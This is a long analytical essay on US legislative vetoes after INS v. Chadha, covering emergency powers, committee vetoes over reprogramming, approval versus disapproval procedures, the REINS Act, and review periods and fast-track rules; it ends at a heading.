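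According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts since *Alaska Airlines* have generally severed legislative vetoes. Courts had begun to do so earlier, and a Justice Department brief describes a 1985 ruling that preserved four years of federal pay plans after the veto over them became invalid. Until a court ruled, nobody could be sure which powers had survived. According to documents in the Reagan Library, this doubt kept the District of Columbia, whose self-government statute contained several vetoes, out of the bond market. The city faced a possible crisis until it agreed with the White House budget office on short-term borrowing. A man facing sexual-assault charges also argued that prosecutors should have charged him under a more lenient local law, because Congress had used an invalid veto to block it.

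### Emergencies and tariffs

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows the cost to Congress when a broad power outlives its check. By declaring an emergency, a President gains access to special powers in more than a hundred other statutes. One of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets him restrict foreign transactions. Congress originally reserved the right to end any emergency by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha* it could have withdrawn the powers or made each emergency expire without its approval. In 1985 it instead replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. (The War Powers Resolution still contains a concurrent-resolution clause of the kind *Chadha* made invalid.)

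Before *Chadha*, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency that the President wanted to keep, but now it takes two thirds of each house.

| Emergency and date of first vote | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, February 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | President vetoed; House override failed, 248–181 |
| Border wall, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | President vetoed; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
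| Covid-19, February 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | President signed |
| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | No vote | 51–48 | Stalled |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | No vote | 49–49 | Failed |
| Brazil tariffs, October 2025 | No vote | 52–48 | Stalled |
| Canada tariffs, October 2025 | No vote | 50–46 | Stalled |
| Worldwide tariffs, October 2025 | No vote | 51–47 | Stalled |
| Canada tariffs, February 2026 | 219–211 | No vote before the Supreme Court's tariff ruling | Overtaken by the ruling |

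Donald Trump declared the border emergency in February 2019 to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Under the 1976 wording, the first pair of votes would have ended it. Some members may have voted for the resolution only because they expected a veto, so a binding vote might have gone differently. But the margins were comfortable, and a dozen Republican senators voted against their own party's President. The Covid-19 resolution succeeded because Joe Biden, who was already planning to end that emergency, signed it.

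The tariff resolutions did not get as far as a veto. House leaders used a procedural rule to prevent a vote for most of a year, and when the House voted on the Canada tariffs in February 2026, its resolution was different from those the Senate had passed. Nine days later the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 did not authorise tariffs.

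Justice Gorsuch described this one-way effect in that case when he warned that delegated powers are hard to retrieve. The Court ended the tariffs by interpreting the statute, but Congress still needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency under which he uses powers the statute does grant.

### The airports fallback clause

Congress can state in a statute what happens to a power if a court strikes down the check on it, so that courts don't have to guess. It did so in the 1986 statute on Washington's airports. The Congressional Research Service explains that if a court order prevented the congressional Board of Review from acting, the airports authority could take none of the actions it had to submit to the board. Severance usually removes the check and leaves the power in place, but under this fallback clause the authority would lose the use of the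 power too. A statute on AGI could contain a similar clause.

The Supreme Court struck down the board's veto in 1991 despite the clause, but the clause kept the authority from making major decisions on its own after the ruling. The authority needed a new law before it could make such decisions again, and Congress used that law to create the second board.

The fallback clause thus gave Congress another chance to design a check, but the courts struck down the second board too, so Congress gained no lasting control. The clause probably also put pressure on Congress, since a freeze on decisions at two busy airports would inconvenience travellers, including its members. A threat to suspend a power is most useful to Congress when the executive needs the power more than Congress does.

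## Why do agencies still obey committee vetoes that no court would enforce?

Agencies obey committee vetoes mainly because the committees that hold them also write the agencies' budgets. If an agency ignores an objection, the committee can take away its freedom to move money the following year. Presidents have called committee vetoes invalid since the 1950s, yet agencies have usually kept asking for approval. Agencies have stopped complying when a President wanted something enough to accept that penalty, as Donald Trump did with the border wall in 2019.

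### What Congress has enacted since 1983

Between the *Chadha* decision in June 1983 and the end of 2013, Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes, according to a survey by Fisher that the Congressional Research Service cites. This is about three times the number from the fifty years before the ruling, but the comparison is misleading because Fisher's total appears to include clauses in annual spending laws. A clause renewed every year for thirty years would then count thirty times. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) found twenty committee vetoes in a single law, the Treasury appropriation for 2002. Fisher's total shows that Congress kept writing these clauses, but it doesn't measure how often agencies obeyed them.

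Most of the newer clauses give the veto to committees, usually the House and Senate Appropriations Committees, and many cover small matters. Under the Treasury appropriation for 1992, for example, officials appointed by the President needed the committees' approval to spend more than $5,000 on redecorating their offices. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 continues the practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that one clause requires both committees to approve certain charges for a working capital fund, which pays for services shared across a department.

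### How an agency asks for approval

The most common requests concern reprogramming, moving money from one programme to another within the same account. Congress appropriates a sum for the whole account and explains in committee reports how it expects the agency to divide the money. The agency can usually depart from that division without breaking the law. Moving money between accounts is a transfer and needs statutory authority, although officials often call both reprogramming.

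The Defense Department wrote its procedure into a financial regulation issued in 2000:

1. The department fills in a form recording how much each programme has, which serves as a baseline.
2. To make a change that needs approval, it sends another form to the Appropriations Committees and, depending on the subject, to the Armed Services or Intelligence Committees.
3. Each committee replies by letter, and the department can appeal against a refusal.
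4. The department waits for the last reply and then moves the lowest amount that any of the committees approved.

If three committees approved $100 million and a fourth approved $60 million, the department would move $60 million. A committee that approved nothing would stop the change.

Presidents often use signing statements, the written comments they issue when they sign a bill, to object to approval clauses. George H. W. Bush wrote of the 1992 Treasury law that he would treat its committee vetoes as "having no legal force or effect". He was right under *Chadha*, but his statement did not change the agencies' incentives. Fisher argues that Presidents can risk a confrontation over principle, whereas agencies have to deal with the same committees year after year.

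Committees also have leverage because an agency's authority to transfer money often lasts only one year. A committee can end that authority by leaving it out of the next spending bill. The President could veto the bill, but he would also be rejecting the rest of the agency's money.

Courts have allowed agencies to defer to committees voluntarily. In *City of Alexandria v. United States* (1984), a statute required the government's property agency to notify committees before certain sales of surplus property. The agency's own rules let a sale proceed after 35 days if no committee objected. A trial court thought this was an unconstitutional committee veto, but the federal appeals court reversed, finding nothing unconstitutional in an agency's choice to respect a committee's objection. An agency can therefore lawfully act as if a committee's veto were binding, even though the committee cannot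 sue to enforce it under *Chadha*.

### What each side gets from the bargain

The bargain dates from the Second World War, when the Navy needed land faster than Congress could authorise each purchase. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005) describes an informal system that began in 1942. In 1943, Navy Secretary Frank Knox told the House Naval Affairs Committee that he would reach agreement with the naval committees before making final commitments, which meant he did not need a separate law for each site. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 1944.

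Harry Truman vetoed a 1951 bill extending the Navy's committee-review requirement to the other services, mostly because he expected delays. The House voted 312 to 68 to override him, and he signed a similar requirement later that year. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told members that the Navy had dropped plans for a $30 million aircraft-engine plant after the committee asked it to look again and it found existing facilities. Vinson was defending his own committee's power, but the example shows how review could save money without a formal veto.

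The Reagan administration tested the bargain after *Chadha*. In 1984 Ronald Reagan signed a spending law but objected to seven clauses requiring committee approval. Congress had limited spending on particular NASA programmes but let NASA exceed the limits with the committees' permission. According to Fisher, the House Appropriations Committee responded to Reagan's objection by saying it would repeal both the permission clause and NASA's authority to exceed the limits. NASA would then need a new law whenever a project cost more than planned.

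NASA's administrator, James Beggs, proposed that Congress move the limits from the law to the conference report, which explains what the two houses expect but does not bind agencies. In return, he promised that NASA would not exceed the limits without the committees' approval. NASA was still keeping the promise when Fisher wrote in 1993.

In 1987 James Miller, who ran the White House budget office, objected to a clause requiring "written prior approval" from the Appropriations Committees before the administration moved foreign aid money between accounts. The House committee threatened to repeal both the veto and the power to move money. David Obey, who chaired the subcommittee on foreign aid, said "the hell with it, spend the money like we appropriated it". Miller backed down, but he raised the objection again the next year, and Congress removed both the clause and the power.

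In 1989 the two sides agreed on new wording. The administration would follow the committees' "regular notification procedures", which meant telling them about each transfer and waiting fifteen days. The administration could legally go ahead over an objection, but it would probably lose its power to transfer funds the following year.

These cases are good evidence that the threat can work, because the administration objected in principle and still chose to bargain. But Fisher also thought that *Chadha* had made lawmaking more covert. An outsider can read a veto clause in a statute but might not know about a promise in a letter or a rule in a budget manual.

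### When the threat fails

In 2019, besides declaring an emergency to pay for the border wall, Trump relied on a statute that let the Defense Department build fences to block drug smuggling. The department's counter-drug account did not hold enough money, so in March the acting Defense Secretary, Patrick Shanahan, ordered $1 billion transferred into it. He notified the committees but did not ask for their approval, setting aside the department's policy of doing so as a matter of comity. The Democratic chairmen of the House Armed Services Committee and the defense appropriations subcommittee refused consent, but the department went ahead. It transferred another $1.5 billion in May.

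Shanahan told the House Armed Services Committee that the department understood it might lose a privilege. The House then tried to carry out the threat by voting to sharply cut the department's transfer authority for 2020. But Republicans controlled the Senate, and the final law left the main authority at $4 billion. In February 2020 the department moved another $3.8 billion towards the wall. When opponents sued over the first transfers, the main legal question was whether those transfers met the conditions in the transfer statute, which allowed transfers only for unforeseen military needs and not for items Congress had denied. The Supreme Court let construction continue during the litigation.

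The 1989 compromise over foreign aid came under similar strain in 2025. The annual aid law required the administration to consult the committees before reorganising or closing an aid agency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to committee leaders in early February about a possible reorganisation of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), but the administration had already frozen most foreign aid and begun removing staff. On 28 March it sent formal notice of its plan to dissolve the agency. Agencies normally cooperate with the committees to protect next year's budget, but the administration wanted USAID to have no budget, so the committees had little influence.

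In both cases the White House, not the agency's own budget officials, made the decision. The Defense Department risked losing its transfer authority, while Trump got the wall money. A President may also leave office before Congress can retaliate, or his party may control one chamber and protect him there, as happened with the 2020 transfer authority. Informal vetoes are therefore weakest on the President's highest priorities, for which he will accept the most harm to an agency. Committees can lose influence over arms sales in the same way, because their "holds" on proposed sales are also informal.

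But a President who cares strongly about a decision may have to bargain if he needs new money. In 1989 Secretary of State James Baker wanted $50 million in humanitarian aid for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. To get it, he agreed that the Contras would receive nothing after 30 November unless congressional leaders and the relevant committees sent letters of approval. The White House counsel objected that this looked like an unconstitutional legislative veto, and four members of Congress sued. A court dismissed the case, partly because the members lacked standing.

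Baker needed Congress to get the aid, but Trump found existing money for the wall. A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most cognitive work, might resemble either case. Committees would have more influence if the project needed large new appropriations each year than if the President could pay for it from existing accounts or rely on private companies.

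### How much did Chadha matter?

Scholars disagree about whether these informal arrangements make up for what Congress lost in 1983. *Reassessing the Legislative Veto* (Bradley 2021) disputes the claim that *Chadha* is a chief reason Presidents face too few limits when they use delegated powers, arguing that Congress has developed many formal and informal workarounds. The political scientist Michael Berry has studied how committee vetoes survived the ruling. *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) credits his book with helping to change its author's mind. The author had blamed *Chadha* for weakening Congress's control over emergencies, but now thinks the larger failure was that Congress did not use the veto effectively while it had one.

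On the other side, the Congressional Research Service cites law professor Josh Chafetz's *The Chadha Presidency* (2026) for the view that the ruling helped enlarge presidential power at Congress's expense. Emergency powers provide the best support for this view. Glassman points out in *SCOTUS, tariffs, IEEPA, and the legislative veto* that Congress never enacted the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in its present form, which lacks a legislative veto. Committee vetoes do not replace it, because a President can impose sanctions without asking a committee to release money.

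Trump's 2019 vetoes of two resolutions against the border-wall emergency support Chafetz's argument. The tariff emergencies of 2025 are harder to interpret. Talking Points Memo's *Republicans Could Stop Trump’s Tariffs, But Keep Voting to Make Themselves Powerless* described a procedural block on House votes. The block would have worked just as well if the resolutions had not needed the President's signature, so *Chadha* does not fully explain why the House failed to act. But members also knew that Trump would probably veto anything they passed, which made it easier to give up the vote.

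Congress has sometimes limited a President on a major issue by other means. According to Lawfare, Barack Obama accepted restrictions on moving detainees out of Guantánamo Bay in 2011 because he did not want government funding to lapse. Unlike a committee's objection, those restrictions were binding because Congress put them in a spending law.

The requests that committees refused would provide better evidence. If agencies dropped those plans about as often after 1983 as before, even when the White House supported them, Bradley and Berry would have a strong case. If agencies kept obeying on routine matters but more often defied committees over the President's priorities, the evidence would favour Chafetz. Researchers would also need to know which plans agencies abandoned before making a formal request, because committees may have the most influence over those plans.

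The available cases suggest that each side is right about a different kind of decision. Committees have kept much of their control over routine spending, where they can threaten to withdraw something the agency needs. They have no comparable leverage over the use of emergency powers, where the loss of the legislative veto still matters.

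## Does it matter whether Congress must approve or must disapprove?

The choice matters because the two procedures have opposite results when Congress does nothing, and often when Congress and the President disagree. Under a disapproval procedure, an executive decision takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it, so a President can protect the decision with a veto that just over a third of one house votes to sustain. Under an approval procedure, the decision takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution for it, so the President ordinarily needs a majority in both houses. Approval gives Congress back most of the control it lost in *Chadha*, but it takes up more of Congress's time, and scholars disagree about whether Congress can require it for powers that agencies already have.

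### One decision under three procedures

Suppose a President makes a decision that 55 of the 100 senators and 230 of the 435 representatives oppose. Every member votes, nobody changes sides, and fast-track rules guarantee a vote in each chamber.

Under a one-house veto, the House votes 230 to 205 against the decision and it falls. The Senate doesn't need to vote.

Under a disapproval procedure, suppose 230 representatives and 55 senators pass a joint resolution against the decision and the President vetoes it. With every member voting, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The President can therefore block it with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators, and he has 205 and 45. His decision takes effect even though majorities in both houses voted against it.

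Under an approval procedure, the President's supporters need to pass a joint resolution, and a loss in either house blocks the decision. They have 205 votes in the House and 45 in the Senate, so they lose in both and the decision does not take effect.

The results change with the number of opponents:

| Members opposed to the decision | One-house veto | Disapproval procedure | Approval procedure |
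|---|---|---|---|
| 55 senators, 230 representatives | Blocked | Takes effect | Blocked |
| 45 senators, 230 representatives | Blocked | Takes effect | Blocked |
| 45 senators, 205 representatives | Takes effect | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| 70 senators, 300 representatives | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any number, but neither house votes | Takes effect | Takes effect | Blocked |

The one-house veto and the approval procedure produce the same result whenever both houses vote. They differ only when Congress does not act, which is often. In Chadha's batch, 334 people could stay because neither house vetoed the suspension of their deportation. Under an approval procedure, they would have remained deportable until Congress passed a law for them.

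Fast-track rules also help the decision's opponents under a disapproval procedure and the President under an approval procedure. Without these rules, the 55 senators in the example could not overcome a filibuster of a disapproval resolution, so the President would not need to use his veto. Under an approval procedure without these rules, 41 senators could use the filibuster to block a decision that majorities in both houses support.

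### When disapproval can still succeed

The Congressional Research Service identifies four situations in which a disapproval procedure may still be useful to Congress:

- **The presidency has changed hands.** A new President may be glad to sign a resolution against his predecessor's decision. Congress has overturned agency rules in this way under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which created a disapproval procedure for them.
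- **The President does not control the body that made the decision.** Congress has a fast-track procedure for reviewing most laws passed by the District of Columbia's local government, for example, and a President may have no wish to defend them.
- **The President supports the decision but will not veto the resolution.** He may think that a fight with Congress would cost him too much politically.
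- **Two thirds of each house oppose the decision.** Congress can then override a veto.

Of these, only an override lets Congress stop a decision the sitting President is determined to keep. Congress failed to override Trump's 2019 vetoes of resolutions against the border-wall emergency and against arms sales.

If Congress waits for a new President, it may be too late to reverse a decision. Congress can cancel a rule two years after an agency issues it, although companies may already have spent money on complying. But it cannot undo a deportation or recover weapons that a buyer has used. A disapproval procedure therefore protects Congress least when a decision takes effect quickly and is hard to reverse.

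### What an approval procedure costs

A President is unlikely to veto a resolution approving his own proposal, so requiring approval largely removes the veto problem. But Congress may be too slow to approve an urgent decision. It may also fail to vote on a decision it supports because other business comes first. If the executive makes many proposals of the same kind, voting on them can take up much of the legislative calendar.

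After 1948, every suspension of deportation needed the approval of both houses of Congress. Requiring approval suits decisions that are rare and important enough to justify a vote on each one.

Approval also gives Congress control only at the start. Once Congress has enacted an approval resolution, stopping the action ordinarily takes another law, which the President can veto. A Congress that expects to change its mind could approve an action for a limited period, so that the President must seek renewal.

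Some statutes combine the two procedures. The decision takes effect at the end of the review period unless Congress disapproves it, but Congress can also approve it early so that it takes effect sooner. Hoover's reorganisation law of 1932 and the energy act of 1975 contained early versions of this arrangement. Some fast-track rules allow one amendment that turns a resolution of disapproval into one of approval, or the reverse, so that members can settle the matter in a single debate.

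To comply with *Chadha*, Congress would have to use joint resolutions both to approve and to disapprove decisions. A procedure that combines the two helps an executive who wants to act quickly, but it does not help opponents of the decision, who still need two thirds of each house to override a veto. Congress can also require approval for some decisions in a field and let others take effect unless it disapproves, as it does with nuclear cooperation agreements.

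### Reorganisation power before and after Chadha

The President's power to reorganise federal agencies seems to be a natural test of the approval model, because Congress replaced its one-house veto over that power with an approval procedure in 1984. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) traces the power from Hoover's 1932 bargain to recent attempts to revive it.

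The Reorganization Act of 1949 let either house reject a President's plan by simple resolution and gave that resolution fast-track treatment. Congress had never made plans so easy to defeat, yet most took effect. Harry Truman submitted 41 plans in his second term, 36 of them connected to the work of Hoover's commission on government organisation. Later Presidents used the power to create the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953, the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978.

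Justice White's count in his *Chadha* dissent, 23 rejections out of 115 plans, includes plans subject to a two-house veto and implies that about four plans in five survived. Presidents probably held back some plans that they expected to lose, so the count does not show how many changes Congress prevented. But the default clearly helped presidents. Jimmy Carter's administration admitted that Congress would not pass its proposal for a Department of Natural Resources as an ordinary bill. It tried unsuccessfully to use a reorganisation plan instead, describing the change as a renaming of the Interior Department to get round a ban on creating new departments.

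Congress had been narrowing the power for years before *Chadha*. In 1971 it limited Presidents to one plan every thirty days and one subject per plan. In 1977 it barred them from using plans to abolish enforcement functions, programmes created by statute, or independent regulatory agencies. It also let the power lapse from 1973 to 1977 and again from early 1981.

After *Chadha*, members of Congress worried that courts might question the agencies and offices that Presidents had created under an invalid veto clause. In 1984, Congress passed a law ratifying all the reorganization plans that had taken effect. Another law that year, Public Law 98-614, replaced the one-house resolution with a joint resolution of approval. Under the text in the House rules manual, failure to act on the resolution in time counts as disapproval.

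Under the bill, both houses would have to vote for a plan within 90 days. A Reagan administration statement, now in the Reagan Library, objected that the bill would further limit the President's flexibility.

No President ever used the new procedure. The Senate passed the bill on 11 October 1984 and adjourned the next day. Ronald Reagan signed it on 8 November. His power to submit a plan expired on 31 December, but he could submit one only while Congress was in session, and the Senate did not return until 3 January. Congress has not renewed the power.

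### Why did the power lapse?

One explanation is that requiring Congress's approval made the power too hard to use, and another is that Presidents no longer wanted it much. The timing suggests that this requirement didn't cause the original lapse, since the power expired in 1981, two years before *Chadha*, and Carter had submitted the last plan in 1980.

The requests after 1984 also suggest that needing Congress's approval did not deter Presidents who wanted the power. Reagan's administration sought renewal in three successive budgets, despite its earlier objection to the procedure. George W. Bush asked in 2002 for a permanent power with fast-track approval of his plans. Barack Obama asked in 2012, intending to start by merging six trade and business agencies. George H. W. Bush and Biden apparently made no request, and neither did Bill Clinton, although his administration's main review of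 government recommended renewal.

Congress was the more consistent obstacle. In 2004 the House passed a version that covered intelligence agencies, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. At a Senate hearing on Obama's proposal, the senior Republican on the committee pointed out that Congress had recently created the Department of Homeland Security and reformed the intelligence agencies through ordinary laws. She did not want a faster process to weaken Congress's ability to consider and amend such changes.

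Congress may have reason to refuse even a procedure that requires its own approval. Under the 1984 rules, senators could not filibuster a reorganisation plan and neither house could freely amend it, so a President whose party controlled both houses could get a reorganisation through Congress more easily than an ordinary bill. When a Senate committee considered renewing the procedure in 2018, it added a requirement that three fifths of the Senate approve a plan, unless at least five senators from each party sponsored the resolution. This would have restored much of the protection that the minority party lost under the fast-track rules.

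The Reorganizing Government Act of 2025, introduced in both houses that February, would renew the approval procedure through 2026 and make it more consequential by letting a plan abolish entire departments, independent regulatory agencies and programmes created by statute. A House committee voted to report the House bill in March, and both bills were still pending in December. Meanwhile, Trump was reorganising and shrinking agencies without the power the bills would grant, and had announced the dissolution of USAID. Presidents have less reason to bargain for that power if they can achieve much of the same result without it.

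No plan has ever reached a vote under the 1984 rules, so the record is little evidence of how often Congress would approve a President's plans. It does show that Congress may hesitate to grant a power, even when it keeps the final vote, if fast-track rules weaken the minority's ability to resist.

### The REINS Act

Under the proposed Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, an agency's "major rule", broadly one with a large economic effect, could not take effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The House has passed versions of the bill several times, but it has never become law, so no court has ruled on it.

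The idea dates from the months after *Chadha*. In a 1984 memorandum in the Reagan Library file *JGR/Legislative Veto (4 of 6)*, John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, described two kinds of bill before Congress. One would make agencies submit all their rules and wait 90 days, so that Congress could pass a law against any it disliked. The other would require congressional approval for every major rule. Roberts thought losing the legislative veto would make Congress delegate more carefully, because it would no longer get a "second bite" at an agency's decision. An approval procedure would restore that opportunity.

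Supporters and opponents disagree first about whether Congress could handle the work. Levin, in *The REINS Act*, expects more votes than Congress could manage and sees a serious risk that important rules would stall. Adler (2013), in *Placing 'REINS' on Regulations*, thinks critics exaggerate the effect on regulation and sees the bill mainly as a way to make Congress accountable for major rules. Congress's experience with deportations supports Levin's concern. However, there would be far fewer major rules than there were deportation cases, and fast-track procedures would bring them to a vote.

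The constitutional dispute is about whether the bill would amount to a one-house veto. Adler argues that it would not, because a joint resolution must pass both houses and go to the President, as *Chadha* requires. The law professor Jonathan Siegel defends the bill by arguing that it would in effect withdraw the agencies' power to issue major rules. An agency could then only propose such a rule, and a house that refused to approve it would be declining to change the law, as it does whenever it rejects a bill.

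Levin calls this "proposal theory" a fiction. Agencies would still prepare major rules under the statutes that already authorise them, and would follow the same procedures as for other rules, including public notice and a chance to comment. He concludes that the agency would be exercising a power it already had, and that either house could cancel the rule by refusing to act.

### A proposal or an existing power?

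Suppose a statute lets an agency limit a pollutant. Congress could repeal the agency's power to set limits that cost industry more than a certain amount, and tell the agency to send Congress a draft whenever it thinks a stricter limit is necessary. The draft would have no legal force, so if the Senate ignored it, the law would not change.

Congress could instead leave the agency's power in place and provide that any costly limit takes effect only if a joint resolution approves it. The agency would complete the usual process and issue a rule, but the Senate could still keep it from taking effect by doing nothing. The practical result would be the same as before. Levin objects that in this case the Senate would be blocking the use of a power that Congress had already granted by law.

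The supporters of the REINS Act have the better argument under *Chadha* itself. The vote against Chadha failed Chief Justice Burger's test because it changed Chadha's legal rights, whereas a house that fails to approve a major rule leaves everyone's rights and duties as they were. The REINS Act would also be a law, so it could narrow the powers that earlier laws gave to agencies.

Levin is right that either house could block a rule, but either house can also block any bill, so this power alone cannot make the procedure unconstitutional. His objection has more force against the way the bill treats a rule after Congress approves it. Under the bill, the rule would remain an agency rule, and approval would not prevent court challenges to it. This makes it harder to describe the rule as a proposal that Congress had enacted.

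The Center for Progressive Reform's *Why the REINS Act Is Unconstitutional* rejects the comparison with a one-house veto but raises a separate objection to the approval requirement. It argues that a measure passed by both houses and signed by the President must be a statute. Yet under the REINS Act, a court could still strike down an approved rule because the agency lacked authority or made a procedural mistake, and the agency could later amend or repeal the rule by itself.

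Siegel had answered part of this objection by pointing to the Controlled Substances Act, which lists illegal drugs but lets the Attorney General add or remove them. The article replies that that Act expressly grants the Attorney General this power and specifies the findings he must make, whereas the REINS Act does neither for approved rules.

This objection seems weaker than Levin's. A joint resolution under the REINS Act would have a legal effect, because it would remove a statutory bar that kept the rule from operating. Congress can remove that bar without turning the rule into a statute. The 1984 reorganisation law also made plans depend on a joint resolution of approval, contrary to the article's claim that nothing like the REINS Act has existed before. The precedent is imperfect, because a President's power to put a plan into effect came from the reorganisation law itself, whereas agencies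 get their power to issue rules from hundreds of statutes other than the REINS Act.

Even the Center for Progressive Reform accepts that Congress could withdraw the agencies' power over major rules and ask them for proposals instead, although it thinks this would be very bad policy. The Congressional Research Service considers an approval procedure safer for true proposals than for actions that existing law already authorises. A Congress that wants the final say over an executive decision can reduce the legal risk by first repealing any statutory power to make that decision alone. If it only adds an approval requirement, it leaves room to argue that the older power still exists. Repeal would not settle the matter if a President claims that his power comes from the Constitution, because Congress cannot take away by statute a power that it did not grant.

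## How do review periods and fast-track rules force a vote?

A review period makes the executive wait after it reports a decision to Congress. Fast-track rules then move a resolution on that decision past the committees, schedules and long debates that stop most bills. Courts accept waiting periods because Congress still has to pass a law to change the decision. The two devices do not always produce a vote, because opponents can exploit any step that the fast-track rules leave out, and a majority of either house can suspend them without asking the other house or the President.

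### Why a waiting period is lawful

The Supreme Court approved a waiting period in 1941, in a dispute about its own rules. A 1934 statute let the Court write rules of procedure for federal trial courts, but it had to submit them to Congress first, and they could not take effect until the session ended. The plaintiff in *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* had sued over an injury and refused a medical examination that one of these rules allowed. She argued that the Court had no authority to make the rule. The Court answered, among other things, that Congress had time to examine the rule and let it stand.

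In footnote 9 of *Chadha*, the Supreme Court cited *Sibbach* with approval and distinguished the waiting period for procedural rules from a legislative veto. Neither house could cancel a rule by its own vote, but Congress could use the waiting period to pass a law blocking it. In 1973 Congress passed a law that stopped the Court's proposed rules of evidence from taking effect, and in 1975 it enacted its own version.

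A waiting period changes what an official may lawfully do, which was Burger's test for a legislative act. But Congress imposes the wait when it passes the original statute, with the President's signature or over his veto. If the period is fixed, no member or committee decides afterwards which decisions must wait.

Congress can also choose how much of a decision to suspend during the review period. Usually the executive cannot carry out a decision until the period ends. But under the Impoundment Control Act, a President who proposes to cancel spending may withhold the money while Congress considers the proposal.

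### Counting the days

The length of a 30-day review period depends on which days the statute counts. If it counts calendar days, a President who reports a decision at the start of the August recess may be free to act before Congress returns. Counting only days when Congress is in session prevents this but can delay an urgent decision for months. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can also exclude weekends and holidays, and that a careful drafter will say whether the day the report arrives counts.

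Some statutes count time in legislative days. A legislative day starts when a chamber formally opens and ends when it adjourns, so it can last several calendar days if the chamber recesses overnight instead of adjourning.

A period counted in working days can last much longer than the same number of calendar days. The Congressional Review Act, the 1996 statute on agency rules, uses periods of about 60 working days. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service estimated that the last 60 working days of the session that ended on 3 January had spanned four and a half months.

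### Can Congress lengthen the wait by its own vote?

A fixed review period can run out while the President is deciding whether to sign a disapproval resolution. Congress addressed this problem in the Russia Sanctions Review Act of 2017. A President who wants to lift certain sanctions on Russia must report to Congress and ordinarily wait 30 days. If both houses pass a disapproval resolution in that time, the wait continues while he decides whether to sign it. If he vetoes it, he must wait longer so that Congress can try to override the veto.

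The extension raises a constitutional question because Congress triggers it by a vote on a measure that has not yet become law. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such a clause. The closest decisions are appeals court rulings on contract protests and on the second airports Board of Review.

In *Ameron v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1986), the Third Circuit upheld the pause that a losing bidder's protest imposes on a government contract. It reasoned that the agency could sometimes proceed despite the protest and could reject the Comptroller General's recommendation, and that the Comptroller General could take only the time he needed to resolve the protest. The court thought any intrusion on the executive was too small to matter. In *Lear Siegler v. Lehman* (1988), the Ninth Circuit also upheld the pause, but declined to classify it as legislative or executive. It instead weighed Congress's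 need for information and oversight against the disruption to the executive.

In *Hechinger* (1994), the D.C. Circuit distinguished both decisions. A bidder's protest starts the delay in a contract case, whereas the airports board could decide on its own to delay a plan, and the airport authority could not override the board.

Like the airports statute, the Russia law lets Congress choose whether to start the extension and does not let the President override it. But the extension is short and only protects the process that *Chadha* requires. The airports board could cause a delay without a vote of either house, while the Russia law requires both houses to pass a measure that goes to the President. These differences make the extension easier to defend, although the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome of a challenge hard to predict.

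Congress could avoid the question by setting a review period long enough from the start to cover a veto and an attempted override. Every decision would then have to wait that long, including those nobody opposed, unless Congress also provided a way to approve a decision early.

Congress came close to testing the Russia law in January 2019, when the Treasury planned to lift sanctions on companies linked to the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. The House voted 362 to 53 to disapprove the plan. In the Senate, 57 members voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, so the resolution failed and the longer wait never began.

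### The parts of a fast-track rule

That resolution failed because the law had left the Senate's ordinary limit on ending debate in place. A complete set of fast-track rules deals with each point at which a resolution can stall:

1. **Fixed text.** The statute prescribes the wording of the resolution, usually a sentence that approves or disapproves a named decision. Otherwise members could spend the review period arguing over the wording or adding other policies.
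2. **Compulsory introduction.** A named member, such as a committee chair, must introduce the resolution. The 1984 reorganisation law included this requirement. It matters most under an approval procedure, where a decision could fail because nobody had introduced a resolution for it.
3. **Discharge from committee.** If the committee misses a deadline, the resolution leaves it automatically or members can vote to remove it. A hostile chair therefore cannot bury it.
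4. **Privileged access to the floor.** Members can move to take up the resolution ahead of other business, even if the chamber's leaders have not scheduled it.
5. **Limits on debate.** Members vote after a set number of hours, which prevents a filibuster in the Senate.
6. **No amendments.** Opponents cannot change the resolution to divide its supporters or make the two houses' versions differ.
7. **Automatic pairing.** When one house has passed its resolution, the other votes on the same measure. Without this step, each house can pass its own version and send nothing to the President, as had happened with the Canada tariff resolutions by February 2026.

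Few statutes contain every part for both houses, and Congress sometimes leaves one out deliberately.

### The Iran agreement of 2015

In May 2015 Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in preparation for an agreement with Iran. In July the United States and five other powers agreed to ease sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The act gave Congress 60 days to review an agreement submitted that summer. During that time Barack Obama could not waive the sanctions Congress had imposed by statute. Congress could stop him from waiving them afterwards by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

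The act did not limit Senate debate on that resolution. A motion to end debate failed on 10 September, with 58 senators in favour and 42 against, and the resolution's supporters failed twice more the following week. The House had meanwhile voted 269 to 162 against a bill to approve the agreement. The review period ended on 17 September, and Obama could begin lifting sanctions without needing a veto. The act did contain fast-track rules for restoring sanctions if Iran broke the agreement.

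The agreement would probably have survived without the filibuster. Obama had promised to veto a disapproval resolution, and he had 42 supporters in the Senate, more than the 34 he needed to sustain the veto. The filibuster meant that he didn't have to use the veto, and it prevented a formal vote of disapproval by both houses.

Any group of senators large enough to override a veto can also end a filibuster. The lack of a debate limit therefore changes the legal result only when the President would let the resolution become law. New Presidents have done so with Congressional Review Act resolutions against their predecessors' rules.

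### One rule under the Congressional Review Act

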